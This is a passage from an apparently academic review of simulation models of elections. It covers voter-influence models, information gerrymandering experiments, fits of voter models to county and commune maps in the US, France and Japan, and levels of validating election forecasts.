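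The neighbour term has the wrong sign for a model of conformity, so it pushes voters apart. If two voters on one axis stand at 0.5 and 0.4, and conformity and charisma are both 0.5, the term adds 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 to the first voter's position and subtracts 0.025 from the second's. They move to 0.525 and 0.375, and the gap between them grows from 0.1 to 0.15. Using *y* − *x* instead would shrink the gap to 0.05. The term would still add up the neighbours' influence without dividing by their number, so a voter with 100 neighbours whose average position was 0.02 away would move 0.5, which is 25 times the distance to that average.

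These may be errors only in the write-up and not in the program. They matter because the model's main result depends on where voters end up. When the run stops, each voter chooses the nearest candidate she still tolerates within her openness radius, and abstains if there is none. Voters who repel one another are more likely to end up with no candidate within that radius. Bouachrine and Adam list both diverging opinions and scandals as causes of abstention in their runs.

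### Reproducing an abstention rate

In the simulated scenarios, scandals tended to coincide with higher abstention and to benefit the candidates closest to the one involved. Both results follow almost directly from the voting rule. If voters' positions don't change, dismissing a candidate can only add abstainers, and the candidate's former supporters who still vote choose the next nearest candidate by definition.

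Bouachrine and Adam also claim that the model can reproduce and explain the abstention rate in the real first round, 22.23 per cent, but they report no simulated rate to compare with it. A match would prove little, because the model can produce a similar rate without a scandal. If four scandal-free candidates stand in the middle of the four quarters of the square and every voter has an openness radius of 0.25, the circles around the candidates cover π/4 of the square, and the 21.5 per cent of voters outside them abstain before anybody has moved. Abstention was also about 20.5 per cent in the first round of 2012, so a scandal would have to explain a rise of less than two points.

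The project collected polls, search data and two sets of tweets, but used none of them to set the voters' starting positions. Bouachrine and Adam leave validation for later. They propose to start the model from the French political scene at the beginning of the campaign, check it against the real result, and only then ask what would have happened without the Fillon scandal. That is the right order, and until someone follows it, the model can illustrate how a scandal might work but cannot show what effect this one had.

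### Voters who hear different things

Soutif and colleagues left out conversations to isolate the effect of polls. Bouachrine and Adam's voters do respond to neighbours, but in that model a neighbour is anyone with similar opinions, even if the two have never met. The objection to such models is that people learn about an election partly from those around them, who are not a random sample of the electorate. Voters therefore form different impressions of the same race. People in the same circle err in the same direction, and such errors can change who wins.

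The doorstep experiments are good evidence that people who live together influence one another's turnout. Field evidence on the choice of candidate is weaker.

The assumption that contacts are not a random sample is much easier to defend, and it can make a large difference. In the example election of a hundred voters, 25 support C. If a C supporter had eight contacts drawn at random from the other 99 voters, the chance that most of them also supported C would be about 2 per cent. On average, fewer than one of the 25 would have mostly C supporters as contacts. If friends choose one another for their views, or live in the same few streets, most of the 25 easily could.

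Suppose 15 of C's 25 supporters see mostly C supporters around them, so they believe C is doing well and stay with C. The other ten switch, seven to L and three to R.

| Situation | L | C | R | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody votes sincerely | 35 | 25 | 40 | R |
| Everybody follows the same poll | 53 | 0 | 47 | L |
| Fifteen of C's supporters stay | 42 | 15 | 43 | R |

Voters' preferences do not change in the last row, and the ten deserters reason exactly as they did when everybody followed the poll. R wins by one vote because 11 of the 15 who stayed would have preferred L to R. The result also depends on which ten desert. If eight had gone to L and two to R, L would have won by 43 to 42.

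A modeller could get the same 42, 15 and 43 without any contacts, by assuming that 15 of C's supporters are stubborn. The two models would give different results if voters saw a reliable poll, because misinformed supporters would desert C and stubborn ones would stay.

This is also the weak point of the argument. A voter who reads polls can discover that her friends are unusual, so the argument holds only if the 15 either miss the polls or trust their friends more. Few people may fit that description in a national contest with daily polling. The argument is more plausible in a parliamentary election, where a national poll gives little information about who can win in one constituency.

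### Discussion networks and Duverger's law

Strategic voters can bring about the two-candidate race of Duverger's law only if they know which candidates are hopeless, and Clough built her 2007 model around this condition. *The Echo Chamber* (Tsang and Larson, 2016) describes the model as having 169 voters on a 13 by 13 grid, who judge the race by the people near them. Clough found that mixed contacts favour a two-party result, but her voters have no poll to correct their view of the race.

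Tsang and Larson made the mechanism more explicit. Each of their voters assumes that her contacts are representative, adds one to each candidate's count so that no outcome is impossible, and works out which ties her ballot could make or break. Suppose a C supporter has eight contacts, and five back C, two back R and one backs L. She estimates their shares as 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11, so she concludes that C leads with 55 per cent and that she has no reason to switch. If two of her contacts backed C, three L and three R, she would see a race between L and R.

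In their simulations, also with 169 voters, fewer people voted strategically when their contacts shared their views, and this hurt the electorate as a whole. In ordinary random networks with four candidates, the winner under sincere voting was on average about 23 per cent worse for voters, measured by total squared distance, than the winner under strategic voting. In a simulation in *When Networks Mislead* (Lee and Hsiao, 2025), partisan networks filter out honest mistakes, which helps voters, but also spread strategic bluffing, which biases them.

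Clough's result did not hold everywhere. Tsang and Larson measured how close each election came to Duverger's prediction by dividing the third candidate's votes by the runner-up's. In the hundred-voter example, this ratio is 25/35, or 0.71, with sincere votes and 15/42, or 0.36, when fifteen of C's supporters stay. When voters had 12 contacts on average, the ratio was below 0.1 in about 80 per cent of random networks and 65 per cent of comparable like-minded ones, which agrees with Clough. With only eight contacts, the like-minded version of the random network came closest to two-candidate competition of all the network types they tried. So like-minded contacts can favour or hinder a third candidate, depending partly on how many contacts people have.

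### An experiment with human voters

In *Information gerrymandering and undemocratic decisions*, a 2019 paper in *Nature*, Stewart, Mosleh and colleagues tested whether the pattern of contacts alone can change a vote. They recruited 2,520 people online for a voting game. Each game had 24 places, 12 for each of two teams, and lasted four minutes. Players could change their declared vote at any time while watching a poll of some of the other players. If one team got more than 60 per cent of the votes (at least 15), its members received a payoff of 2 and their opponents 0.5. Otherwise nobody received anything. A player whose side looked beaten therefore had a reason to switch, much like a supporter of C.

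In the baseline games, each player's poll covered three players from each team. The researchers then rearranged who saw whom, but each player still saw, and was seen by, the same number of others. Such an arrangement can favour one team, as district boundaries can. If every poll covers six players, the polls have 144 places in total, 72 for each team.

| Players | Yellow players in each one's poll | Purple players in each one's poll |
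|---|---|---|
| 12 yellow | 4 | 2 |
| 6 purple | 4 | 2 |
| 6 purple | 0 | 6 |

Each team still fills 72 places, but 18 of the 24 players see a yellow majority. Purple wastes half of its influence on six players who already support it. Stewart and colleagues call this information gerrymandering and measure it by the influence gap, the difference between the two teams' average scores. A player whose poll contains a share Δ of her own team scores Δ if that share is at least one half and −(1 − Δ) if it is less. Here yellow averages 0.67 and purple 0.17, so the gap is 0.5, the same as in Stewart and colleagues' gerrymandered games.

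The researchers used the baseline games to estimate how likely players were to back their own team, depending on what the poll showed and how much time remained. They then used those estimates to predict the other games and compared the predictions with the results.

| Game | Favoured team's vote: predicted | Favoured team's vote: observed | Games with a winner: predicted | Games with a winner: observed |
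|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced polls (baseline) | 50% | 48% | 63% | 55% |
| One team gerrymanders | 60% | 57% | 47% | 45% |
| One team has well-placed bots | 56% | 53% | 19% | 18% |
| Both teams see mostly their own side | 50% | 51% | 18% | 15% |
| Both teams have bots | 50% | 50% | 1% | 0% |

(In games that favoured neither team, the vote share is that of one of the two. The bots always voted for their own team.)

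The four kinds of game that the researchers did not use to estimate behaviour provide validation in the strict sense, and the model came close on all of them. It overstated the advantage from gerrymandering and from bots by about three points each. The gerrymandering team also won significantly more often than its opponents, while the team with bots gained votes but did not win significantly more often.

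A model in which everybody sees the same poll would predict the same result for the baseline and gerrymandered games, since team sizes, payoffs and the amount of influence per player are identical. The size of the effect in a real election is unknown, because the players had held their loyalties for only four minutes and the payoffs rewarded agreement. Players also knew that their polls covered only part of the group, but unlike real voters they had no public poll to check them against.

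### Districts that all look the same

Without local influence or local differences, a simulated country is also far too uniform. Suppose every voter independently chooses party A with probability one half. The standard deviation of A's share in a district of *n* voters is then 0.5/√*n* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi 2004, *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*). With 100,000 voters, that is 0.16 percentage points, so 95 per cent of such districts would fall between 49.7 and 50.3 per cent. *Is the Voter Model a model for voters?* (Fernández-Gracia, Suchecki and colleagues 2013) reports that real counties in American presidential elections vary by about 11 points, some 70 times as much. Voters choosing independently would produce that much variation only in counties of about 20 people.

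A national poll or scandal does not make districts differ more if all voters react to it alike. If it raises every voter's probability of choosing A from 50 to 52 per cent, A's share rises by two points in every district and the differences between districts stay as small as before.

The error is large when districts elect members of a parliament. If district results had a standard deviation of 0.16 points, a party with 52 per cent of the national vote would win every seat. If they were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 11 points, it would win about 57 per cent of seats.

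Results can vary widely between districts even if voters don't influence one another, because districts differ in age, income and religion. A model can produce this variation by giving voters those characteristics, without any interaction between them, as some forecasts do. A wide spread therefore rules out only a model in which voters choose independently and all have the same probabilities. Gelman and colleagues tested the coin-tossing version of that model on American and European elections and rejected it, partly because it predicts too many close results in large electorates.

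### When a common signal is enough

If people mix at random and have more than a handful of contacts, a model can reasonably replace their conversations with one accurate poll for everybody. Tsang and Larson point out that a voter who observes randomly chosen others is in effect reading her own small poll. These polls differ from voter to voter, but their errors don't systematically favour any candidate. In Tsang and Larson's simulations, the share of strategic voters soon levelled off as contacts increased.

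Leaving out conversations between voters also does little harm if the voters' characteristics already reflect the influence of those conversations. The respondents to Voter Autrement had lived through the campaign and its family arguments by the time they reported their votes, so a simulation that started from their marks and then added conversations might count the same influence twice. This defence holds for describing the election as it was, but not for estimating how France would have voted without the Fillon scandal, because people would then have had different conversations.

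Geographical clusters are harder to leave out of a model. *Dislike of general opinion makes for tight elections* (Devauchelle, Szymczak and Nowakowski, 2024) simulates 94 voters on a grid who tend to agree with their neighbours but to oppose whichever side leads the national polls. When neighbours have a strong influence and there are no polls, nearly all voters end up on the same side. With polls, they divide into two compact camps of almost equal size. Voters deep inside a camp follow their neighbours, but those on the border, whose neighbours are evenly divided, turn against the leading side, so the border moves until the camps are about equal.

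Voters who toss coins also divide 50 to 50, so the national total is the same for both electorates. On average, half of a coin-tosser's neighbours agree with her, compared with nine tenths in the divided society. A model with only polls could match the national result but could not produce the map.

Tipping points are a less clear-cut case, since a common signal can cause them too. In the hundred-voter example, seven people who changed their preference moved sixty ballots through the poll alone. *Phase transitions in voting simulated by an intelligent Ising model* (2025) gives another example, adapting a physics model of magnets in which neighbours tend to align. Its polls strengthen the pull between neighbours, which equals 1 + *km*², where *m* is the national lead as a fraction of all voters and *k* is people's sensitivity to polls. With *k* = 10, the pull is 1.4 when opinion divides 60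 to 40 and 4.6 when it divides 80 to 20. A larger lead therefore strengthens the pull, which enlarges the lead further, and opinion can polarise abruptly even along a simple chain of voters.

However, a model without local ties cannot represent a swing that starts in one town and does not spread to the next. It may also exaggerate how sudden a change is, as the simplified turnout model did until it included households.

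## Models fitted to election maps

An election map gives a modeller thousands of numbers to match, whereas a national result gives only one per party. Physicists in particular have used such maps to test models of how voters influence the people around them. They look for patterns that recur across elections, regardless of who stood or who won, and try to build a model that reproduces them.

### What the maps have in common

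Fernández-Gracia and colleagues found two patterns in the county results of US presidential elections from 1980 to 2012. A party's average vote share across counties changed from one election to the next, but the counties spread out around that average in roughly the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of about 11 points. Nearby counties also voted alike, and the similarity faded slowly with distance.

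Borghesi and Bouchaud (2010), in *Spatial correlations in vote statistics*, had already measured the same slow fading in France, using the turnout of some 36,000 communes (municipalities) at 13 national elections since 1992. Averaged over the elections, the correlation between two communes *r* kilometres apart was about

0.065 × ln(300/*r*),

and close to zero beyond 300 km. This gives 0.22 at 10 km, 0.15 at 30 km and 0.07 at 100 km, so each doubling of the distance subtracts the same 0.045. If the similarity instead halved every 10 km, the correlation at 100 km would be below 0.001.

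A model has to produce both patterns at once, which is hard because strong influence between neighbours spreads similarity over long distances but also tends to reduce the variation between places.

### Copying a random contact

Most of these models start from the voter model, in which an agent repeatedly copies the choice of a random contact. *Mean First Passage Time of the Symmetric Noisy Voter Model* (2025) traces it to a model of two species competing for territory. At each step, that model replaces the occupant of a random grid site with a copy of a neighbour.

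Suppose ten voters all know one another, and six of them support A. At the next step, a B supporter copies an A supporter with probability 4/10 × 6/9, and an A supporter copies a B supporter with probability 6/10 × 4/9. These probabilities are equal, as they are for any other split, so A's support moves up and down at random until it reaches ten or zero. Then nobody has a different choice to copy, and nothing more changes. Because gains and losses are equally likely at every step, A's chance of ending up with all ten voters equals its starting share, 60 per cent.

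Real electorates don't become unanimous, so modellers add noise by letting voters sometimes change their choice without copying anyone. Even a unanimous group then occasionally produces a dissenter, whom others can copy. Most groups end up close to unanimous for one side or the other if copying dominates, but stay close to an even split if noise does.

### Copying at home and at work

The commuting model of Fernández-Gracia and colleagues applies noisy copying to the whole United States. Each simulated voter has a home county and a work county. With probability *α* she interacts with someone who lives in her home county, and otherwise with someone who works in her work county. She then imperfectly copies that person's choice.

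Take the group of people who live in one county and work in another, and let *v* be the Democratic share among them. If *h* is the Democratic share among all residents of the home county and *w* the share among everybody who works in the other, *v* changes at the rate

*αh* + (1 − *α*)*w* − *v* + noise.

If *h* is 40 per cent, *w* is 60 per cent and *α* is one half, the commuters are drawn towards 50 per cent, and a group that starts at 30 per cent will move up. This slightly raises the Democratic share in both counties, which affects other commuters with other destinations, so opinions can spread across the country without anyone moving house.

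The populations of 3,117 counties and the 162,131 commuting links between them come from census data. Fernández-Gracia and colleagues set *α* at one half because Americans with jobs spend about eight waking hours at work and about eight elsewhere. Other values give similar results once the noise is readjusted, except 0 and 1, at which counties never affect one another.

They calibrated the remaining parameter, the strength of the noise, *D*. Starting from the real 2000 results, they ran the model for 1,000 steps at each of many noise levels and measured how widely the counties were spread. With *D* = 0.005 the counties became too similar, and with *D* = 0.35 they drifted apart and neighbours no longer resembled each other. The model matched the real spread of 11 points at *D* = 0.021, the value used in the main simulations, although the paper also gives the best value as 0.03.

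The word "noise" is a little misleading here. The equations multiply each random push by the size of the group, so everyone with the same home and workplace is pushed in the same direction at once. Independent mistakes by thousands of commuters would nearly cancel out. Fernández-Gracia and colleagues say that the noise term covers all influences other than contact between peers, including local media. Their model of social influence therefore depends on shared local shocks to keep the counties' vote shares from converging.

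They also had to convert steps into years. A county's vote share drifts further from its starting point over more elections, and the simulated drift matched the real drift at ten steps per election. At that rate, the 1,000-step runs used to set the noise level cover 400 years, but they use the commuting pattern from a single census throughout.

The calibration used only the spread of the vote shares, yet the model also reproduced the slow decline of similarity with distance and the spread of results between congressional districts and between states, which is evidence in its favour. When the researchers kept only the links between adjacent counties and recalibrated, the simulated similarity no longer matched the data, and when they rewired all the links at random, it disappeared. The model therefore needs contacts that reach beyond adjacent counties but become rarer with distance. Visits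 to relatives and phone calls to old friends presumably follow the same pattern, so the fit can't show that commuting in particular is responsible.

Fernández-Gracia and colleagues tested the model directly by simulating one election from the 2000 results and comparing each county's departure from the national average with its real departure in 2004. In 80 per cent of cases the ratio of the two was between 0.6 and 1.5 for counties, and between 0.9 and 1.1 for congressional districts. The test was less demanding than it looks, because most counties vote much as they did four years earlier. A forecast that repeated the 2000 map might have done as well, and the paper doesn't report that comparison. The model also doesn't predict the national average, and therefore doesn't predict the winner.

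### A local mood that spreads

Borghesi and Bouchaud explained the French maps without any copying of votes. In their model, a person votes if her inclination to do so exceeds a threshold. Her inclination is the sum of a personal part and a local part, which they call the cultural field. The field in each town drifts towards the average of the surrounding towns, and local events such as a factory closure give it random pushes. In symbols, the field *φ* obeys

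∂*φ*/∂*t* = *D*∇²*φ* + noise,

the equation for heat spreading across a plate that receives random warming and cooling. (Here *D* is the speed of spreading, not the strength of the noise.) In two dimensions, this equation produces a correlation that falls with the logarithm of distance. When Borghesi and Bouchaud simulated it with the actual locations of the communes, the correlation reached zero at about 270 km, close to the real figure.

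They gave two arguments against copying. First, people can't imitate each other's votes on election day because they learn the result only afterwards. Second, in a threshold model, imitation strong enough to link distant towns is also strong enough to push whole towns one way or the other. The distribution of turnout would then be wide or have two peaks, but the real one is narrow with a single peak.

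The commuting model avoids both. Its voters copy one another's opinions between elections, and random copying has no tipping point. At large scales, it also reduces to a noisy diffusion equation like the French model's, so the two models fit the same pattern for the same mathematical reason. The spreading term in the French model can also be interpreted in more than one way, since Borghesi and Bouchaud say that people may carry local culture with them either by visiting nearby towns or by moving there.

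The equation also predicts that the correlation between a commune's turnout at two elections falls with the logarithm of the years between them, half as steeply as it falls with distance. In the data, the fall was roughly logarithmic but about twice as steep as predicted. Borghesi and Bouchaud still found the agreement satisfying, and suggested that slow changes specific to each town might explain the difference.

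Borghesi and Bouchaud found that turnout varied between small communes about twice as much as it would if residents decided independently. Families voting or abstaining together could explain this. For example, if voters decided in groups, with two thirds of the groups containing only one person and each larger size a third as common as the one before, the electorate would behave as though it were half its size. Lasting differences between towns could also explain it. Borghesi and Bouchaud separated the two explanations by comparing elections, since chance variation from family voting would change each time, while differences between towns would last. Much of the extra variation persisted, and they could fit the data without any family voting. Yet the doorstep experiments found that one person's turnout does affect another's in the same home, so town totals may not reveal influence that an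 experiment can detect.

### Supporters who never change

Sano, Hisakado and Mori (2016), in *Mean Field Voter Model of Election to the House of Representatives*, objected that the commuting model works only if its noise is finely tuned. They argued that a model of society should be more robust, and proposed one for Japan in which voters influence only others in their own region. Fixed supporters always vote for the same party, while floating voters copy randomly chosen voters in their region. Because floating voters keep copying fixed supporters, who never switch, the region can't become unanimous.

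On average over time, the floating voters split between the parties in the same proportions as the fixed supporters, but with large fluctuations. If a share *μ* of the fixed supporters back a party, the variance of the floating voters' support for it is *μ*(1 − *μ*)/(*φ* + 1), where *φ* is now the number of fixed supporters who influence them. Sano and colleagues estimated *φ* at 10.8. With *μ* = 0.4, the standard deviation is then about 14 points among the floating voters, and about 5 points in the whole region if a third of its voters float. Taken literally, the estimate would mean that only about eleven fixed supporters influence a region's floating voters, so *φ* is better understood as a measure of spread than as a head count.

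The data came from 488 regions in which the Liberal Democrats, the Democratic Party and at least one other candidate all stood at five successive elections between 2003 and 2014. The estimated share of floating voters was between 32 and 37 per cent, compared with 26 to 39 per cent in polls by the broadcaster NHK. The polls were not used in the fitting, so the agreement is modest validation.

As in France and America, the similarity between regions fell with the logarithm of distance. Sano and colleagues attribute this to fixed supporters, whose numbers differ from place to place for historical reasons. Each region's lasting level of party support showed nearly the same pattern as the votes, but this was close to guaranteed because they had calculated that level by averaging the region's own votes over the five elections. The model shows that influence between regions isn't needed to produce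 the pattern, but it takes the geography of party support as given and can't explain how it arose.

The model also fits imperfectly, as the paper acknowledges. In 16 to 30 per cent of regions, depending on the election, the calculation gave the floating voters a negative number of votes for some party, so the researchers treated every voter in those regions as floating. Support for smaller parties fluctuated much more than the model allows.

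### Neighbouring counties that swing together

Two members of the same team then found a pattern in American data that lasting local differences can't explain. Mori, Hisakado and Nakayama (2019), in *A voter model on networks and multivariate beta distribution*, studied 3,105 counties at the ten presidential elections from 1980 to 2016. They removed the national swing and split the rest of each county's result into its long-run average and its departure from that average at each election. The departures of neighbouring counties had a correlation of 83 per cent, higher than the correlation between their long-run averages. When a county was more Republican than its average, the county next door usually was too.

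If each county had a fixed character and its voters ignored everyone outside, these departures would be independent. Mori and colleagues therefore let voters copy people in neighbouring counties as well as in their own. With each county linked to its five nearest neighbours, the model reproduced the joint movements and their decline with distance quite well. But this required influence between counties more than a thousand times the weight of local loyalties, which made all counties converge to the same long-run average. The parameter for voters whom nobody influences was about 0.03 of a person per county. Mori and colleagues conclude that the model needs fixed supporters like those in the Japanese model.

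However, the joint swings don't prove influence either. In ecology, the Moran effect occurs when separate animal populations rise and fall together because they share the same weather. *The Geographic Moran Effect* (2026) applies the idea to county votes, using a single factor that changes over time, and each county has its own sensitivity to it. The estimated factor closely follows the national Republican vote share, including its decline around 2008 to 2012 and its later rise.

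Suppose the factor raises the Republican share by 4 points nationally, by 8 in two neighbouring farming counties and by 2 in a distant city. Subtracting the national swing leaves +4, +4 and −2. The farming counties appear to move together, even if nobody in one has spoken to anyone in the other. Mori and colleagues subtracted the same national swing from every county, so their method would count this kind of joint movement as local.

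### Voters who change address but not party

In *Compartmental voter model* (Kononovicius, 2019), voters never change their minds. They move between polling districts and prefer those with many supporters of their own party. A party supporter's rate of moving to a district is a constant *ε* plus the number of that party's supporters already there, unless the district is full. With *ε* = 25, she moves to a district with 50 fellow supporters at three times the rate she moves to one with none.

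These rates have the same mathematical form as those of the noisy voter model, with the constant in place of noise and the attraction of like-minded people in place of copying. The simulated results resembled the spread of party shares across 89 polling stations in Vilnius, Lithuania, in the 1992 parliamentary election. With different settings, the same program also approximated the distributions of ethnic groups in London and occupations in Sheffield, which supports the view that it captures where people live and nothing specifically political.

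Kononovicius concludes that the variation between districts can arise without anyone changing their opinion. His model gives districts no locations, so it cannot yet explain why nearby districts vote more alike than distant ones. Its fit to the Vilnius data challenges only models whose evidence is the spread of vote shares.

### A century of contagion?

One attempt to measure influence rests on exactly that evidence. Braha and de Aguiar (2016), in *Voting Contagion*, analysed US presidential elections from 1920 to 2012 with a voter model that contains some agents who never change. These agents stand for everything outside a voter's social circle, such as the media, party loyalty and ideology. The weaker they are, the more the voters follow one another, and the more widely county results vary. If counties with *N* voters each have an average share *μ*, the variance of their shares is

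*S* × *μ*(1 − *μ*)/*N*,

where *S* is the social influence index. Independent voters give *S* = 1. If counties of 10,000 voters have an average share of 50 per cent and a standard deviation of 10 points, *S* is 0.01 × 10,000/0.25 = 400.

Braha and de Aguiar found that the index rose over the century, with a clear break in 1984. It was low in the Great Plains and high in New York, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and, from 1988, on the Pacific coast. They relate the rise to weakening party loyalty. They relate the regional contrast partly to personality, since people in the Plains appear less open to new ideas in surveys.

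The method assumes that all counties in a state face the same outside influences. If a mining county and a university county vote differently because of who lives there, the difference shows up in the index as contagion. The excellent reported fit doesn't remove this problem, because it mainly means that the county vote shares follow a bell curve, which many processes produce.

The index also depends on the number of voters per county. If that number doubles and the standard deviation stays at 10 points, *S* doubles to 800. Americans cast about 27 million presidential votes in 1920 and 129 million in 2012, while the number of counties hardly changed, so the index would have risen almost fivefold even if the standard deviation had stayed the same. In 2012, New Jersey had about 170,000 votes per county and Nebraska about 8,500, so with equal standard deviations New Jersey's index would be 20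 times Nebraska's. Some of the trend and much of the map may therefore reflect population, and neither is good evidence that Americans influence one another more than they used to.

### Three histories of one map

All these disputes are cases of equifinality, in which different mechanisms can produce the same map. Suppose two towns, East and West, each have 1,000 voters, divided equally between parties A and B. Some years later, A has 600 votes in East and 400 in West. People may have copied their neighbours, so that 100 switched to A in East and 100 switched to B in West. Or nobody may have changed party, and 100 A supporters moved from West to East while 100 B supporters moved the other way. Or an A government may have saved East's factory and closed West's, and in response 100 voters in East switched to A and 100 in West switched to B.

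The election results are identical in all three histories, and a better model of the results can't tell them apart. Information about individuals can.

| Explanation | Voters who changed party (from a panel survey) | A voter who moves from West to East | A voter whose neighbours a canvasser persuades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence between neighbours | 200 | Tends to shift towards A | Tends to shift too |
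| Like-minded people living together | None | Keeps her party | Unaffected |
| A shared local cause | 200 | May shift, if East's economy now matters to her | Unaffected |

A panel survey, which questions the same people repeatedly, would reveal the second history, but only randomised contact can distinguish the first from the third. More detailed data on who meets whom don't help much on their own. *Physical partisan proximity outweighs online ties in predicting US voting outcomes* (2024) relates county votes to residents' exposure to each party's supporters in person and online, but people may meet because they already have a lot in common.

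### Following people who move

Cantoni and Pons (2022), in *Does Context Outweigh Individual Characteristics in Driving Voting Behavior?*, followed American voters who moved. They found that location explains 37 per cent of the variation in turnout between states, and individual characteristics explain 63 per cent. If turnout in two states differs by 20 points, moving from one to the other therefore changes a person's likelihood of voting by about 7 points. Location's share of the variation in party affiliation was only slightly smaller. This evidence contradicts both models in which nobody changes and models in which everybody adapts completely.

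Adults choose where to move, and someone whose politics are already changing may choose a place that matches their new views. Brown, Cantoni and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Childhood Environment on Political Behavior*, reduced this problem by comparing children who moved between the same two counties at different ages. The families made the same choice, but children who moved younger spent longer in the new county. Growing up among peers who were 10 percentage points more likely to affiliate with the Republicans made a child 4.7 points more likely to do so. The effect was especially strong during adolescence. Brown and colleagues attribute the result to both statewide and more local forces, which could include schools and local news as well as friends.

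A German study, *Seeking Opportunity in the Knowledge Economy* (Consiglio and Kurer, 2025), suggests that conditions in the new place matter too. It used a panel survey from 2010 to 2020 and rated each district by its jobs, innovation and amenities. People who moved to districts with better opportunities participated more in politics, placed themselves further left and supported far-right parties less. Moving in general had very little systematic effect. The better-off districts already voted this way, so newcomers may have adapted to their neighbours, but a good job alone could also have changed their views. The study can't fully separate these explanations, although following the same people over time reduces bias from who chooses to move.

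Smaller areas make shared causes easier to exclude, because two streets in one town usually have the same employers and television stations. For his 2022 dissertation, *Partisan Conversion and Partisan Activation*, Jacob Brown recorded the partisanship of every American voter's neighbours over a decade. According to Boston University's *You've Heard of Red States and Blue States*, he found that people who live in more Democratic or Republican places become more likely to register as their neighbours do. PoliSciData's summary of Brown's 2025 journal article adds that voters judge the partisan make-up of their immediate neighbourhood accurately and have more contact with neighbours of their own party.

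This is the closest any of these studies comes to the copying that the voter model assumes, but nobody assigned the neighbours at random. Canvassing experiments have used random assignment to study the equivalent influence on turnout. Many American states also publish voters' party registration, so an experimenter could canvass randomly chosen homes and check whether the people next door later changed their registration. Modellers could then use a measured strength of influence between neighbours instead of adjusting it until the simulated map looks right.

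## Reconstructions of past elections and forecasts of new ones

Most models fitted to election maps don't try to predict who wins. Other modellers simulate a particular election, some to reconstruct a result they already know and a few to publish a forecast before the vote. In both cases the simulated vote shares can be very close to the official ones, but how much a close match proves depends on what the modeller knew when the program ran.

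### Five levels of validation

Some tests are much easier for a wrong model to pass than others.

| Level | What the modeller shows | How a wrong model can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible rules | Each agent behaves as research on real voters would lead one to expect | Sensible rules can combine into an unrealistic electorate |
| Reproduced patterns | The output shares a general feature with real elections, such as neighbouring counties voting alike | Other mechanisms produce the same feature |
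| Fit to a known result | Some choice of parameters returns a particular past result | With enough parameters, almost any model can do this |
| Fit to a result held back | A model adjusted on some elections also returns another one | The modeller tries many versions and keeps the one that works |
| Forecast published beforehand | The model's figure was public before the vote | The election was easy to call, or the modeller was lucky |

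Calibrating a model to a known result is still useful, because a model that can't reproduce the result under any settings is missing something. A held-back result counts as validation only if the modeller doesn't use it to choose or adjust the model. Someone who tries forty versions on the held-back election and publishes the best one has fitted the model to that election. A forecast published before the election avoids this problem because the result doesn't exist yet.

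*How time and pollster history affect U.S. election forecasts* (2024) includes forecasts of both past elections and new ones. Its compartmental model has no individual voters and tracks only the shares of the electorate in a few groups, much as epidemiologists track the healthy and the infected. The paper assembles monthly forecasts for presidential, Senate and governors' races from 2004 to 2022 and compares several ways of treating the polls. Researchers can see which treatment suits those races best because the results are known, but they could not do this for the paper's 2024 forecasts when they appeared, before the vote.

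A close match also needs to be compared with a baseline, and the commuting model of American counties was not. The simplest baseline assumes that the previous result will repeat, and a model deserves credit only for improving on that prediction.

### How many seats the same votes can win

Mitra's models of India and the United States are fitted to known results. Most take each party's overall vote share as an input and calculate only how many seats each party wins, which depends on where its supporters live. For example, in five districts of 100 voters, party D might have 255 supporters and party R 245. If D's supporters are spread evenly, D wins every district by 51 to 49. If 180 of them live in two districts and the other 75 are spread evenly over the remaining three, D wins two seats and R wins three.

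The most successful of Mitra's models gives each party a concentration parameter between 0 and 1. The program assigns each voter first to a party, in proportion to the vote shares, and then to a district. The higher the party's concentration, the more likely the program is to place the voter in a district where many of the party's supporters already live. When the concentration is low, it places the voter almost at random. Here are the average seats over 100 runs in an invented country with 100 districts, where the three parties have 40, 35 and 25 per cent of the vote.

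| Party with concentrated support | Seats for the first party (40%) | Seats for the second (35%) | Seats for the third (25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 45 | 55 | 0 |
| Second only | 67 | 33 | 0 |
| Third only | 78 | 2 | 20 |

The largest party loses the election when only its supporters cluster. The second party falls from 55 seats to 2, although it loses no votes.

Mitra then fitted the model to state elections in Delhi, which has 70 seats. The leading party there won 54 per cent of the vote in both 2015 and 2020, but 67 seats the first time and 62 the second. With its best parameters, the model reproduced both results exactly, 67 to 3 and 62 to 8. That is less impressive than it sounds, because the search could adjust three concentrations to match only two independent numbers, since the three parties' seats must add up to 70. The fit wasn't entirely guaranteed, though, because the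 search also had to match the average vote share of district winners, where it got 54 per cent in 2015 against a real 55.

Mitra estimated the concentrations separately for each election, obtaining 0.74, 0.89 and 0.68 for 2015 and 0.72, 0.80 and 0.72 for 2020. Since the same three parties finished in the same order both times, the study could have run a harder test by keeping the 2015 values and using the model to predict the 2020 seats. The two sets are close enough to make that test interesting, but it's impossible to tell from the values alone whether the 2015 set would have given 62 seats.

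For American presidential elections, Mitra counted 56 units: the states, the District of Columbia, and the congressional districts of Maine and Nebraska, which choose some electors separately. In 2016 the Democrats had 51 per cent of the two-party vote but won only 22 units. Only the concentration model could reproduce this result, with a concentration of 0.99 for the Democrats and 0.02 for the Republicans.

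In a counterfactual, Mitra then raised the Republican figure to 0.99 as well, and the units split 28 to 28. In 2020, the same change would have produced a large Democratic victory.

These counterfactuals count California the same as Wyoming, so a 28–28 split doesn't show who would have become president. They also assume that the concentration parameter represents something real that could have been different. Matching the 22 to 34 result doesn't establish this, because the fit would be just as good if the parameter only compensated for what the model leaves out, such as the very different sizes of the states. A modeller could test the seat counts on a country that redrew its districts between two elections with similar vote shares.

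The simulation of the Indian state of Odisha comes closer to a test because it computes both votes and seats instead of taking the vote shares as given. Its electors belong to five social communities, whose attitudes to the three parties come from a survey taken after the vote.

| Odisha, two elections held together in 2019 | Vote shares (%) | Seats out of 147 |
|---|---|---|
| First election, actual | 48, 34, 18 | 114, 23, 10 |
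| First election, simulated | 51, 31, 18 | 113, 28, 6 |
| Second election, actual | 45, 40, 15 | 88, 52, 7 |
| Second election, simulated | 43, 41, 16 | 89, 58, 0 |

A survey taken after an election largely records how each community voted, so the model's vote shares aren't a prediction. The seats are more telling, and the model correctly gives the leading party a large bonus with electors who ignore one another. When Mitra let them take account of average opinion in their district, the seats moved closer to proportionality and further from the real result. This is one of the few cases in which a modeller has tested a model with and without influence between voters against a real election. The form of influence is crude, though, since every elector gives everyone in the district equal weight.

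### Laver's rules in a Republican primary

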